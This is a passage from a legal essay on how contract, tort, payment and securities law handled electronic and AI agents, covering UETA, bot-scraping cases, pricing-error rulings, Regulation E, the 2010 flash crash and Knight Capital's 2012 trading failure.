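Critics of UCITA objected mainly to its treatment of software licences, including terms that customers saw only after they had paid, rather than to its rules on electronic agents. The law professor Jean Braucher, who followed the project on behalf of consumers, counted 24 state attorneys general and senior staff of the Federal Trade Commission among its opponents and doubters. Some opponents liked UETA. Chow, who served on the drafting committees of both acts, strongly supported UETA and strongly opposed UCITA in *Comments of Stephen Y. Chow, Boston, Massachusetts*. Kaner, a professor of software engineering and a critic of UCITA, thought the UETA meetings he attended were excellent.

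The act's supporters saw it as an attempt to get ahead of technology. Brennan, a California lawyer, praised Article 2B as "a law anticipating the future" and accused its academic opponents of wanting to stop people using electronic agents, among other things. But the exception for electronic mistake was never tested separately, because it was part of a long statute that failed mostly for other reasons. UETA, the shorter act, did much better, and 23 states had adopted it by December 2000, according to Gabriel (2000), who had served on its drafting committee. A legislator comparing the two could reasonably conclude that a law with fewer rules was easier to pass.

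### Europe's intelligent electronic agents

The European Commission briefly mentioned intelligent agents in 1998, when it proposed what became the E-Commerce Directive. Article 9 of the proposal required member states to allow electronic contracts. Kerr quotes a more specific statement from the accompanying material, that member states would "not prevent the use of certain electronic systems as intelligent electronic agents". The directive the EU adopted in 2000 keeps the general rule on electronic contracts but does not mention intelligent agents.

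This was probably not much of a retreat. The statement appeared in the Commission's explanation of article 9, not in the article itself, and such explanations do not normally become part of the final law. It would also have changed little, because a rule against banning electronic agents, like section 14 of UETA, does not determine who is responsible for what they buy.

### Programs as legal persons or legal agents

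Some scholars wanted to make the program a legal person, which is anything that can hold rights and owe duties. The law already treats companies, and sometimes ships, this way. If the towel program were a legal person, it could be a party to the contract, and the hotel might not owe anything for an order that nobody there could have foreseen.

Allen and Widdison considered several grounds for giving computers this status. They saw no moral claim, since a computer has no interest of its own in the deals it makes. They gave more weight to how people treat computers. People already say that a computer plays chess on its own, and might come to say that it makes agreements on its own. The lawyer Curtis Karnow, also in 1996, proposed a "Turing Registry" to pay for harm that no particular person could have prevented. A developer would submit a program for certification and pay a premium that rose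 with the program's intelligence. Websites would reject uncertified programs.

There were strong practical objections to making computers legal persons. A court would need to know whether the person was the hardware, the software or one of many copies, and some programs would keep changing after registration. A program with no money also could not pay for the goods it ordered. Allen and Widdison observed that traders willing to register a computer could get the same certainty by signing an interchange agreement. Their article, which the UETA drafters cited on autonomous computers, thus gave the drafters a good reason not to make computers legal persons.

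Kerr looked for a middle course and found a precedent in Roman slavery. Roman slaves were not legal persons, but they handled much of Rome's commerce and could make contracts that their masters could enforce. The master was bound only if he had authorised the contract beforehand, while the other party was bound regardless. An unscrupulous master could therefore send a slave to make deals he had not authorised, then enforce the ones that favoured him and disown the rest. Kerr concluded that lawmakers could write special rules for intermediaries without making them persons, but should avoid this one-sided rule.

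He therefore proposed that legislatures deem programs to be agents only for the purpose of deciding when the user was bound to outsiders. The program would have no rights or duties. Agency law already allowed something similar, since children acting as agents could make contracts that they could not make for themselves. The user would be bound if the program acted within its actual or apparent authority.

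Suppose the hotel had limited the program to 500 towels but never told the supplier. The order for 4,000 exceeds the program's actual authority, so the supplier must show that the hotel had made the program appear authorized to order that many. A history of orders for 400 would be weak evidence of that. The supplier would have a stronger case if the order were for 600, because after years of valid orders from the program it would have little reason to suspect a limit.

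The proposal also allowed the hotel to ratify an unauthorised order, meaning to adopt it afterwards. This would have given the hotel some of the Roman master's advantage, since it could wait to see whether the price of towels rose before deciding. Agency law limits such delay, for instance when circumstances have materially changed. Kerr would have allowed ratification only if the supplier had known it was dealing with a program acting for somebody else, partly to encourage businesses to disclose that they were using such programs.

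In many disputes his rule and strict attribution would produce the same result. They differ most when an order is strange enough to make a supplier suspicious, but in those cases the law of unilateral mistake may release the hotel anyway. Kerr doubted that it would. He imagined a factory's "super-agent" that monitors stock, chooses suppliers and bids for materials while trying to save warehouse space. Its priorities might lead to a purchase that was logical but that nobody wanted, and a seller who realised this might rush to accept the order. He argued that if the law treats the program's act as the user's own, the user has made no mistake to complain of.

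That claim is too strong for UETA, which keeps the law of mistake available for machine errors. But he had identified a real difficulty, because a hotel that pleads mistake normally has to identify something it wrongly believed. If the program weighed its priorities correctly and no person knew about the order, it is hard to say what the false belief was or who held it.

Other scholars disagreed about how much the law had to change. Lerouge (2000), in *The Use of Electronic Agents Questioned Under Contractual Law*, suggested that minor changes to existing law might be enough. Kis (2004) argued that agency law should not necessarily govern users and their electronic agents. There was also a case for enforcing these contracts without deciding what a program is, because people need reliable arrangements to pursue their aims. The drafters of 1999 had several theories to choose from but no consensus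 to follow.

### Whether it was reasonable to wait

The UETA drafters defended a "minimalist and procedural" act because they thought existing law worked well for electronic transactions once legislatures removed the obstacles to using the medium. They also avoided tying other parts of the act to the technology of 1999. They meant their definition of "electronic" to cover even biological and chemical methods of storing messages, and they gave no special legal effect to any particular security procedure. The approach has lasted, and in 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* applied the act's definition of an electronic agent to AI shopping services.

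Kerr's article is a good argument for waiting. He thought it safe to assume that users would not give electronic agents ambiguous instructions, because people programmed these devices, "for the moment, at least". On that assumption, the law did not need to address whether a program had interpreted its instructions reasonably. People now tell AI agents in ordinary language to find a good deal on towels, and they may disagree afterwards about what counts as one. A statute based on Kerr's assumption would have left out one of the main questions.

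The Canadian working group argued over the status of electronic agents, the Australian experts rejected the UN wording, and the American drafters described the autonomous programs they were leaving to the courts. It is therefore hard to argue that strict attribution became the rule without debate, though critics of the drafters can still say that it became the rule by default.

The complaint about the default is fairer. UETA describes no case where an autonomous program would fail to bind its user, so a judge who wants a quick answer will find the general rule in the introduction and no exceptions. The user must then argue for an exception, so leaving the question open favoured the supplier from the start.

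There are good reasons to favour the supplier. Kerr accepted that users are usually best placed to control the risk and will program and monitor a system more carefully if they have to pay for its mistakes. He compared the user to someone who signs a contract without reading it. But he objected to unlimited liability, which he thought unjust when the developer was at fault and likely to discourage businesses from using autonomous programs. Electronic commerce still grew enormously under these statutes, but most of that growth involved software that followed fixed rules, so it is little evidence for or against his prediction about autonomous programs.

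The drafters were less willing to rely on judges elsewhere in UETA. They wrote that it would be "unacceptable" to leave courts to work out which transactions the act covered, because businesses needed certainty. They could defend treating the two questions differently in 1999, when the act's scope affected every electronic contract and autonomous programs made almost none. That defence weakens as such programs become common. UETA set no date for reviewing the decision to leave autonomy to the courts, and the companies that had traded by electronic data interchange had hardly ever taken their disputes to court.

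## How courts filled the gaps on online terms, bots and pricing errors (2000 to 2022)

Websites dealt with strangers, who were more likely to sue than the trading partners who used electronic data interchange. From 2000 onwards, judges decided whether visitors had agreed to terms they never read, whether site owners could impose terms on visiting bots, and whether buyers could insist on a price that a seller had posted by mistake. The judges applied ordinary contract law and, in some of the bot cases, tort law.

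### Terms that visitors never read

Netscape, which made an early web browser, gave away SmartDownload, a program that made it easier to download files. Visitors to its site got the program by clicking a "Download" button near the bottom of the screen. They would see a sentence asking them to review and agree to a licence only if they scrolled past the button. The licence required almost every dispute to go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. Several users later sued, alleging that SmartDownload secretly sent Netscape information about which files they downloaded. Netscape asked the court to order arbitration.

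Netscape lost *Specht v. Netscape Communications Corp* (2002) in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Applying California contract law, the court held that a "reasonably prudent" internet user would not have known about the licence before clicking. A click shows agreement only if the site has made clear that clicking means agreeing. Netscape had done this for its browser, because users had to click "Yes" to the licence before they could install it. The London car park in *Thornton* had made much the same mistake as Netscape, by displaying its conditions where customers would find them too late.

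Later judges worked out how a site should display its terms. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a bookseller had put a link to its terms close to the buttons customers clicked. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a nearby link was not enough on its own and that site owners had to draw attention to their terms. In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), the court that had decided *Specht* found that a customer did have fair notice. Uber's app warned new users that by creating an account they agreed to its terms, and showed the links underlined and in blue.

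Both rulings influenced Judges Watford and Baker (2022), who refused in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* to send two women's claims to arbitration. The women had visited websites offering free samples and gift cards, and each had clicked a large green "Continue" button. A sentence in tiny grey type above the button stated that the visitor agreed to terms that included mandatory arbitration. The women sued on behalf of people who received unwanted calls and texts after marketers allegedly used the sites to collect their details.

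Watford, writing for the Ninth Circuit, set out a two-part test. Unless a site owner can show that the visitor actually knew about the terms, it must show that the page gave "reasonably conspicuous notice" of them and that the visitor did something that unambiguously expressed agreement. These sites failed both parts. The sentence linking to the terms was barely legible, and its links were the same grey as the words around them. Nothing on the page told visitors that clicking the button counted as agreement, although a few extra words would have fixed that. The Ninth Circuit was still applying the test in 2025, when it refused in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* to enforce terms linked on a fitness company's sign-up pages.

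The test depends on what people notice, so type size, colour and layout matter a lot. They matter much less to a program that reads the text behind the page, where pale grey words are as legible as any others. Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to collect free samples from one of the sites in *Berman*. The agent reads the pale grey notice of the terms and clicks the green button without telling her about them.

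A court might consider what an ordinary person looking at the page would have noticed, in which case the terms would not bind the user, just as if she had visited the site herself. Or the court might treat her as knowing whatever the agent had read, as agency law often does with human agents. She would then fall under the exception for actual knowledge, and would have agreed to terms that the page's design hid from human visitors.

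The first approach seems better. A site owner could tell in advance whether its page was good enough, whether a person or a program visited, and would gain nothing by hiding terms where only programs would find them. Watford also based the standard on the ordinary user, not the expert, and a program that reads every word on a page is more like the expert. The drawback is that a clear notice beside the button would bind the woman even though no person had looked at it. UETA's drafters would probably have accepted that, since they allowed two programs to make a contract whose terms nobody had reviewed. But "notice" would then be largely a fiction, and a user would need her program to tell her what she had agreed to.

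### Programs that came uninvited

Bidder's Edge let shoppers search more than a hundred auction sites at once. To build its database, it sent a program to eBay's site about 100,000 times a day. eBay had permitted this for 90 days in 1999 while the two companies negotiated a licence, but they could not agree on how the program should search. eBay wanted it to search only when a Bidder's Edge customer made a query, but Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings continuously to make its own searches faster. After the talks failed, eBay blocked 169 internet addresses it thought Bidder's Edge was using, and Bidder's Edge got round the blocks by sending requests through other people's computers.

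By the time eBay sued Bidder's Edge, its user agreement banned robots. In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.*, Judge Whyte (2000) found it unclear whether the ban had been in force when Bidder's Edge began using robots on the site, or whether Bidder's Edge had ever agreed to it. He did not need a contract, because eBay also claimed trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone else's movable property, here eBay's computers. In May 2000 he ordered Bidder's Edge to stop using the robots while the case continued.

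eBay had little evidence of harm. By its own figures, the program made up at most 1.53% of the load on its listing servers, and it could not identify any particular disruption. eBay compared the visits to sending an army of 100,000 robots a day into a competitor's store to check prices. Whyte replied that the robots would make up less than 2% of the customers and would be invisible. He granted the order mainly because, if he let Bidder's Edge continue, other companies might copy it until eBay's system slowed down or failed.

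eBay's site also carried a notice written for machines. Under a convention called the Robot Exclusion Standard, a site owner lists in a small file what visiting programs may do, and programmers who want to comply make their programs read the file and obey it. The major search engines did so. This kind of notice avoids the problem of what a reasonable human would have seen, but it only tells a program where it may go. It was not designed to state a price or an arbitration clause.

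The two companies settled in 2001. Bidder's Edge agreed to pay an undisclosed amount and dropped its appeal, the E-Commerce Times reported, so no higher court reviewed the order. In 2003, the California Supreme Court took a narrower view of the same tort in *Intel v. Hamidi*. It held that a former employee who sent thousands of critical emails to Intel's staff had not committed trespass, because the emails did not damage Intel's computers or impair how they worked. A site owner who relied on *eBay* after that therefore had to show more than unwanted visits. An AI shopping agent, like the one Amazon sued Perplexity over in 2025, also visits a site at a customer's request, which is closer to the access eBay had been willing to license.

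Register.com had more success with contract law. It registered domain names and had to give the public access to a database of its customers' contact details. Verio, a competitor in website services, wrote a program that queried the database many times a day to find new customers. Each reply included a notice that anyone who submitted a query agreed not to use the data for mass marketing by email and, in a later version, by post or telephone. Verio argued that it had not agreed to these terms because the notice always arrived after the query.

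Judge Leval (2004), in *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc.*, compared Verio to a visitor at a roadside fruit stand who bites into an apple and only then sees a sign pricing apples at 50 cents. He may owe nothing for that apple, but he can't come back several times a day and eat for free by arguing that he always sees the sign too late. Verio admitted that it knew the terms, so it accepted them each time it took more data, whether or not it had clicked "I agree". The users in *Specht* were different because they had visited once and had probably never seen the licence.

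Leval relied on what Verio's staff knew about the terms, so he did not have to decide whether the program that collected the data could learn of terms or accept them. The case was closer than his fruit stand analogy suggests. A third judge, Fred Parker, began drafting an opinion in Register.com's favour but changed his mind and concluded that the companies might not have made a contract. He died before the court announced its decision, and the two remaining judges attached his draft to their opinion. They were reviewing a preliminary injunction, so they decided only that Register.com was likely to win.

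In a Colorado case, nobody at the Internet Archive, a non-profit that preserves copies of websites, admitted knowing the terms on Suzanne Shell's website. By her count, the Archive's crawler, a program that visits and copies pages automatically, copied her site about 87 times between May 1999 and October 2004. According to a notice on the site, anyone who copied anything entered into a contract to pay $5,000 a page in advance, and another $50,000 each time they failed to do so. In December 2005 Shell demanded $100,000 and asked the Archive to remove her pages, which it did. The Archive asked a court to declare that it had not infringed her copyright, and she counterclaimed for breach of contract, among other things.

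The Internet Archive (2006) argued in a brief that only a person who had read the terms and then chosen to copy could have accepted them. It noted that Shell herself had called it "absurd" to say that a web crawler had accepted her contract. Judge Babcock (2007), in *Internet Archive v. Shell*, wrote that the Archive "may be correct that the absence of human consent" was fatal to her claim, but he refused to dismiss it before she could gather evidence. The Internet Archive (2007) and Shell announced a settlement about ten weeks later, so he never decided the point.

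Ottaviani (2007), a lawyer, wrote in *Can A Spider Enter Into A Binding Contract?* that the court had "sidestepped" that question. He thought section 14 of UETA, the rule on contracts between two electronic agents, should defeat the Archive's argument, but that the lack of human involvement might still matter to whether Shell had presented her terms adequately.

He was probably right that the Archive could not rely only on its staff's ignorance of the terms, if Shell's website counted as an electronic agent. But Shell would still have had to show that copying her pages amounted to acceptance. A crawler that copies every public page it finds does so whether or not the page demands $5,000, so a reasonable site owner could not infer from its visits that the Archive had agreed to anything. If copying alone were enough, any site owner could bind a search engine to pay by writing a price into a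 web page.

A court might find more evidence of acceptance in an AI agent's conduct. If an agent compares the return policies of five shops and chooses one partly for its policy, its conduct depends on the terms, and the shop can more reasonably treat the order as acceptance. The Archive's position would also have been weaker if it had kept copying after Shell's email, because its staff would then have known her terms, as Verio's did.

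### Prices that nobody meant to charge

In January 2003 an employee of Digilandmall, an online retailer in Singapore, accidentally uploaded a training template to its live website. According to *Unilateral Mistake at Common Law and in Equity* (2005), this changed the price of a commercial laser printer from S$3,854 to S$66. Some 784 people ordered more than 4,000 printers before the company corrected the error. In the early hours of January 13, six friends ordered 1,606 of them, worth about S$6.2 million, for S$106,000. The company refused to deliver, and the friends sued.

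In the Singapore High Court case *Chwee Kin Keong and others v. Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2004), a group of friends searched the web for a printer's real price before ordering it at the wrong one. The company's system processed and confirmed their orders automatically. The trial judge, Rajah (2004), held that the company's emails had accepted the orders, unlike the tracking number in the vaccine case, which was only a receipt. But the company did not have to honour the contracts, on the ground of unilateral mistake, because the friends must have realised that the price was wrong.

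The Singapore Court of Appeal upheld the result in *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005). Mistake had been the company's only successful defence. The court also clarified that a contract is void if the buyer actually knew of the mistake, which a court can infer from the circumstances. If the buyer didn't know but should have, a court can set the contract aside only if he also acted unfairly.

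Digilandmall's computers had worked properly, selling at the wrong price a person had posted. A German case decided the same month, January 2005, concerned a software error. An employee of an online retailer set the price of a laptop at €2,650 in the company's stock system, but a fault in the transfer to the website's database changed it to €245. A customer ordered one at the lower price, the company's computer confirmed the order, and the company delivered the laptop. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, let the company rescind the contract and recover the laptop. The judges treated the fault much like a slip of the pen, where someone writes a different figure from the one they meant.

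Under the German Civil Code, a seller can rescind for this kind of mistake even if the buyer noticed nothing wrong. The seller must act promptly and must normally compensate an innocent buyer for losses from relying on the contract. In Singapore, the defence depends on what the buyer knew or should have known. The two approaches give the same result when a laptop is on sale for a tenth of its price. If the website had shown €2,250, which a customer might well take for an ordinary discount, the German seller could still rescind, but a seller in Singapore would probably have to honour the sale.

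German and Singaporean law could also differ when a program does the buying. If a hotel group's purchasing program buys laptops mistakenly priced at €245 overnight, no person at the hotel group has had a chance to suspect an error. A German court could let the seller rescind without considering what the hotel group knew. A Singapore court would first have to decide whose knowledge counted, as Singapore's judges later had to do for trading programs in *Quoine v B2C2*. UNCITRAL had warned of this difficulty in its note on the 2005 treaty.

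Under German law, the retailer could rescind because a person had chosen the right price and software had then garbled it. If pricing software had instead calculated the €245 price from sales data, there would have been no earlier, correct decision to compare it with. The retailer would only have calculated its price badly, and German law does not normally let a seller rescind for that.

In October 2012, the Federal Court of Justice decided a case about a man who had booked flights for two on an airline's website and typed "noch unbekannt", German for "still unknown", as the second passenger's first name and surname. The site warned customers that they could not change a name after booking. The airline's computer accepted the words as a name, confirmed the booking and collected the fare. When the man later tried to name his companion, the airline refused.

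The court held that there was no contract for the second passenger. It interpreted the man's entry as a sensible human recipient would have understood it, and disregarded how the computer would probably process it. A person at the airline would have seen that he had not yet chosen a companion. Like the American judges in the cases on online terms, the German judges relied on an imaginary human reader because no real one was involved. This method should suit AI agents that negotiate in ordinary language, because a judge can read their messages and decide how a person would have understood them. It helps less if two programs exchange only numbers and each number is clear.

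The English High Court considered automated acceptance in a value added tax case, *Software Solutions Partners v HMRC* (2007). The company's software let insurance brokers arrange policies with insurers automatically. The court accepted that an insurer could make a binding contract this way even though nobody at the insurer had reviewed the application. Because the dispute was about tax, the court did not have to consider what would happen if the software issued a policy the insurer did not want.

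### How consistent and how quick the courts were

Judges in these cases made little use of the statutory provisions on electronic agents. In *Specht*, the Second Circuit applied the common law and mentioned electronic agents only in a footnote quoting UCITA, which it said did not govern the case. Leval wrote that internet commerce had "not fundamentally changed the principles of contract". Babcock discussed Shell's contract claim without citing UETA. In Singapore, Rajah considered the local Electronic Transactions Act when discussing the automatic emails, but he decided the case on mistake. These are only a few leading cases, and lower courts may have applied section 14 of UETA in rulings that attracted less attention.

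The likeliest explanation is that hardly anyone disputed what these provisions had settled. By 2002 there was little point in arguing that a contract was invalid merely because a computer had made it. People argued instead about notice, knowledge and mistake, which the drafters had deliberately left to existing law. In that sense, deferral worked as they had intended. The main exception was the Internet Archive, which argued that a contract needs human consent, but the court never ruled on the point.

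Courts agreed most on online terms. New York and California courts applied nearly the same test, although Baker was not sure that the two states' laws were identical "at the margins". The law on bots was less settled. In *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com* (2000), a federal trial court in California doubted that a regular visitor who clicked nothing had accepted the posted terms, and Leval openly disagreed. On pricing errors, the sellers in Singapore and Germany both won, but under rules that would lead to different results in a less obvious case.

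Individual disputes could move quickly. Register.com won an injunction four months after it sued, and eBay won one in about five. The two pricing cases each took about two years from the first order to a final judgment. Appeals were sometimes much slower, and the appeals court took three years to decide *Verio* after hearing arguments.

General rules took longer. The Digilandmall trial ruling came eight years after the UN model law, and *Contract Formation and Mistake in Cyberspace* (Phang, 2005) described it as probably the first case on an internet mistake. The judges in *Specht* applied California law in 2002, but in 2016 a California appeals court still treated the design features a site needed to bind its visitors as a new question. The state's supreme court had not ruled on how contracts form online when Baker wrote in 2022. The two women in *Berman* sued in 2018 and spent four years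 establishing that a court, not an arbitrator, could hear their complaint. Web pages consisted of text, links and buttons throughout this period, so a rule from 2002 was still useful in 2022, but rules about AI agents may go out of date much sooner.

Courts also had few opportunities to consider programs that bought things for people. The nearest example was probably eBay's automatic bidding service, which raises a buyer's bid by just enough to keep him in the lead, up to a maximum he sets. Marshall Block, a seller, sued over the service, arguing that eBay was acting as the buyers' agent, contrary to its user agreement. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the complaint in 2012, according to a news report on the law firm Cooley's website. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2014 because the agreement contained no enforceable promise on the point, so it did not have to decide whether the bidding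 system or eBay was anyone's agent.

Arbitration kept other questions out of court. Companies learned from *Specht* and the later cases how to write a clear notice, and those that did so could usually send customers' complaints to an arbitrator, whose decision sets no precedent and often stays confidential. Spencer Meyer, the customer in the Uber case, had accused the company's chief executive of conspiring with drivers to fix fares through Uber's pricing algorithm. His claim was an early test of whether people break competition law by letting the same program set their prices. After the ruling on Uber's sign-up screen, the claim went to an arbitrator, who found for Uber in 2020.

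## Payments and securities trading, where rule-makers did not wait for courts (1978 to 2018)

Banks and stockbrokers also automated early, but legislators and regulators wrote specific rules for them instead of leaving losses to general contract law. Some rules cover who pays when a machine moves money or shares that nobody meant to move, and others cover what a firm must do beforehand. Judges still interpret some of these rules, but they rarely have to decide what anyone intended.

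### A stolen card and a false wire transfer

Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978, when electronic payments were still new. The act limits what a consumer can lose if someone takes money from her bank account electronically without her authority. The limit depends on how soon she tells the bank. If she reports a stolen debit card within two business days of learning of the theft, she loses at most $50. If she takes longer, the limit is $500. If she does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, she may lose everything the thief takes after those 60 days.

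The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces Regulation E, the detailed rules under the act, and explains the limits with an example. A thief steals a woman's card on Monday. She finds out the same day and has until midnight on Wednesday to tell the bank, but she waits until Friday. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. She bears $50 of the first transfer and $450 of the second, and the bank bears the other $200. According to BankersOnline, she would bear only $150 if the thief had taken $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, because the larger theft would have come before her deadline. The statutory text in Justia's *2016 US Code* (2016) lets the bank charge her for the later transfer only if it shows that prompt notice would have prevented it.

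Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which dates from 1989, governs companies' wire transfers. The bank normally bears the loss if a business customer did not authorise a payment. Community Banking Connections' *Managing the Risk of Unauthorized Payments* explains that the bank can shift that loss to the customer if the two had agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure for checking payment orders, and the bank followed it and acted in good faith. Under New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, the order then takes effect as the customer's own "whether or not authorized".

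Suppose the hotel group's dismissed clerk sends $200,000 from its account to his own. The group and its bank had agreed that every payment would need a password and a second employee's approval, and the clerk knows both sets of credentials. If the bank checked both, the group probably bears the whole loss. It could recover the money by proving that the thief had never worked on its payments and did not get his access through the group, but it can't prove that about the clerk. If the bank skipped the second check, it must refund the full amount.

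According to the official comment, printed by the South Carolina Legislature, good security procedures are the best way to avoid fraud, so the law should reward banks for offering them. Article 13 of the 1996 Model Law also lets a recipient rely on an agreed check, but does not require the check to be reasonable.

Courts still had to decide what was commercially reasonable. In 2014 a company, Choice, argued that a bank needed a person to review every payment order. The Arizona Banker (2014) reported that the court rejected this argument and considered only whether the procedure was reasonable for that customer and that bank. Among other safeguards, the bank had offered to require two people to approve each payment. Article 4A thus left judges a much narrower question than whether a company had agreed to what its computer did.

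### When a consumer's own agent overspends

Suppose a woman gives an AI agent her debit card details and tells it to spend up to $60 on towels, but it spends $600. She would want the bank to treat the payment as unauthorised and apply the $50 limit on her liability.

She would probably fail. Under the act, a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition also excludes transfers by anyone to whom she gave her card or code, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The official commentary applies this exclusion to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority she gave. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, extends this reasoning to AI agents and concludes that the user is responsible even if the agent went beyond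 what she intended.

It is unclear whether software can be a "person" under Regulation E, but this may not matter to the woman's claim. If the agent is only a tool, she started the transfer herself. If the relevant person is the company that runs the agent, she gave that company her card details. She would have a stronger claim if a criminal had hijacked the agent, because she did not give the criminal those details.

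Some lawyers think the bank might still have to pay. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns banks that they could have to cover AI agents' mistakes, because the "errors" they must correct include an incorrect transfer. But a bank that pays the shop exactly what the agent ordered it to pay has hardly made an incorrect transfer. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) argues instead that Regulation E as written leaves the consumer without a remedy. Its example is a shop that mistakenly lists a product at an absurdly high price, which a person would notice but an agent might pay.

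Credit cards come under a different statute, the Truth in Lending Act, which treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thought this arguably covered an agent that exceeded its instructions, but noted that cardholders also have a right to dispute some purchases of goods. The woman might therefore be better off with a credit card, although she may have no grounds for a dispute if the towels are what the shop promised.

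Regulators have not settled how the 1978 act applies to AI agents. Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the act with giving people the confidence to pay electronically, but considers it uncertain how the act applies to AI agents. Its members have a stake in the answer, and it did not call for immediate new regulation. A specific rule can go out of date too. Congress wrote the act's exclusion for people who lend someone a card, and it now leaves the loss with a consumer whose software misinterpreted her instructions.

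### Cancelling trades after the flash crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered soon afterwards. Investors were already nervous about Europe's economy. Bart Chilton, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that one firm had used a trading program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth more than $4 billion. He added that the disruption spread to other markets within minutes. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was designed to make up 9% of trading volume regardless of price or time.

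Some shares traded for a penny and others for about $100,000. Many of these trades were at "stub quotes", prices dealers posted only because they had to quote something. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Minutes of May 24, 2010 Meeting* (2010) record that nearly 70% of the securities with cancelled trades were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments but trade like a single share.

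The exchanges already had rules for cancelling such trades. In 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, announced that an exchange could consider cancelling a trade only if the price was away from the last sale by at least 10% for shares under $25, 5% for those between $25 and $50, and 3% for those above $50 (SEC, 2009). But the exchanges could choose a higher threshold, and on May 6 they chose 60%, measured from prices at 2:40 p.m.

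Suppose an investor's automatic order sold a $40 share during the crash. The exchange cancelled the sale and she kept the share if it sold for $15, but the sale stood if it sold for $17, even though she lost more than half of the share's value. The outcome did not depend on whether the buyer had noticed the mistake. A court applying the law of unilateral mistake would have had to consider what the buyer knew, as Singapore's judges later did in *Quoine v B2C2*.

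Investors objected that nobody had told them the threshold in advance. In *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2010), an order issued that September, the SEC accepted that the process had added to the confusion and approved new rules that removed much of the exchanges' discretion. In an event affecting 20 or more securities, exchanges would normally cancel trades at least 30% away from a reference price. The investor's $17 sale would have qualified for cancellation under this rule, as would any sale of her share at $28 or less. Thresholds were lower for events affecting fewer securities. Exchanges would also pause trading in many large companies' shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% in five minutes.

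Some firms preferred correcting the price to cancelling the trade. A trader who buys a fund cheaply may immediately sell something else to balance the risk. If the exchange then cancels only the purchase, the trader may lose money on the sale. The SEC approved the cancellation rules anyway, partly to avoid delay. An exchange normally had to act within 30 minutes of detecting an erroneous trade, whereas the sellers in the Singapore and German pricing cases waited about two years.

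### The Market Access Rule and Knight Capital

Cancelling a trade deals with a bad order only after it has reached the market. In January 2010, more than three months before the flash crash, the SEC proposed a rule to stop such orders earlier. Brokers were letting some customers send orders to exchanges under the brokers' identification codes without any check, a practice called naked access. By one estimate, it accounted for 38% of daily US share trading.

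The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second would send 120,000 in two minutes. If each order was for 300 shares at $20, they would be worth $720 million. The SEC also had the example of September 2008, when erroneous orders from one firm briefly pushed Google's share price down by 93%.

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010. It requires brokers to have automatic checks designed to block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit or look like mistakes. With limited exceptions, the broker must control these checks directly. Every year the broker must review them, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

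Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of US share trading, had been subject to the rule for a year when its own system failed. In July 2012 it installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. On August 1, the new orders activated the old program, which could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough shares to fill an order.

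Knight's servers turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, which activated the old program there too.

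Most of Knight's trades stood. Under the 2010 rules, exchanges could cancel trades in an event this large only if the prices were at least 30% away from normal. Knight's trading had coincided with price moves of more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks. Knight therefore bore the loss from the orders its machine had sent, much as it would have under the old tool rule.

Knight agreed in October 2013 to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was small compared with the loss. The SEC (2013) announced that this was the first case under the Market Access Rule, and its investigation produced an unusually detailed account of the failure. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Its compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded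 that they met the rule. The rule described the danger accurately but depended on Knight to recognise it in its own systems.

### Europe's rules on testing and stopping

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, in force since January 2018, deal with many of the weaknesses that Knight's failure exposed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to test trading programs separately from the live system before using them. A designated person must approve each program and every substantial update, and the firm must record who changed the software and when.

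Before the firm starts a program, it must limit the number and value of the orders the program can send, among other things. If the program repeats a strategy too many times, the system must disable it until a named member of staff turns it back on. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of an unexpected event. The firm must also have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all orders that have not yet gone through. Cancelling orders would not have undone the trades Knight had already made, so the limits and the automatic shut-off matter more.

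The regulation also makes a firm fully responsible for meeting the rules when it uses software bought from a supplier, although the firm may be able to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract. The 1996 Model Law and UETA had left the division of responsibility between users and providers to other law.

A firm's testing methods must ensure that a trading program "does not behave in an unintended manner", a requirement that would be hard to apply to AI agents. A firm can test fixed instructions against that standard fairly well, but an AI agent may respond differently to the same situation on another day, and its user may want it to find options that nobody had thought of.

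### Why specific rules were possible, and what they cost

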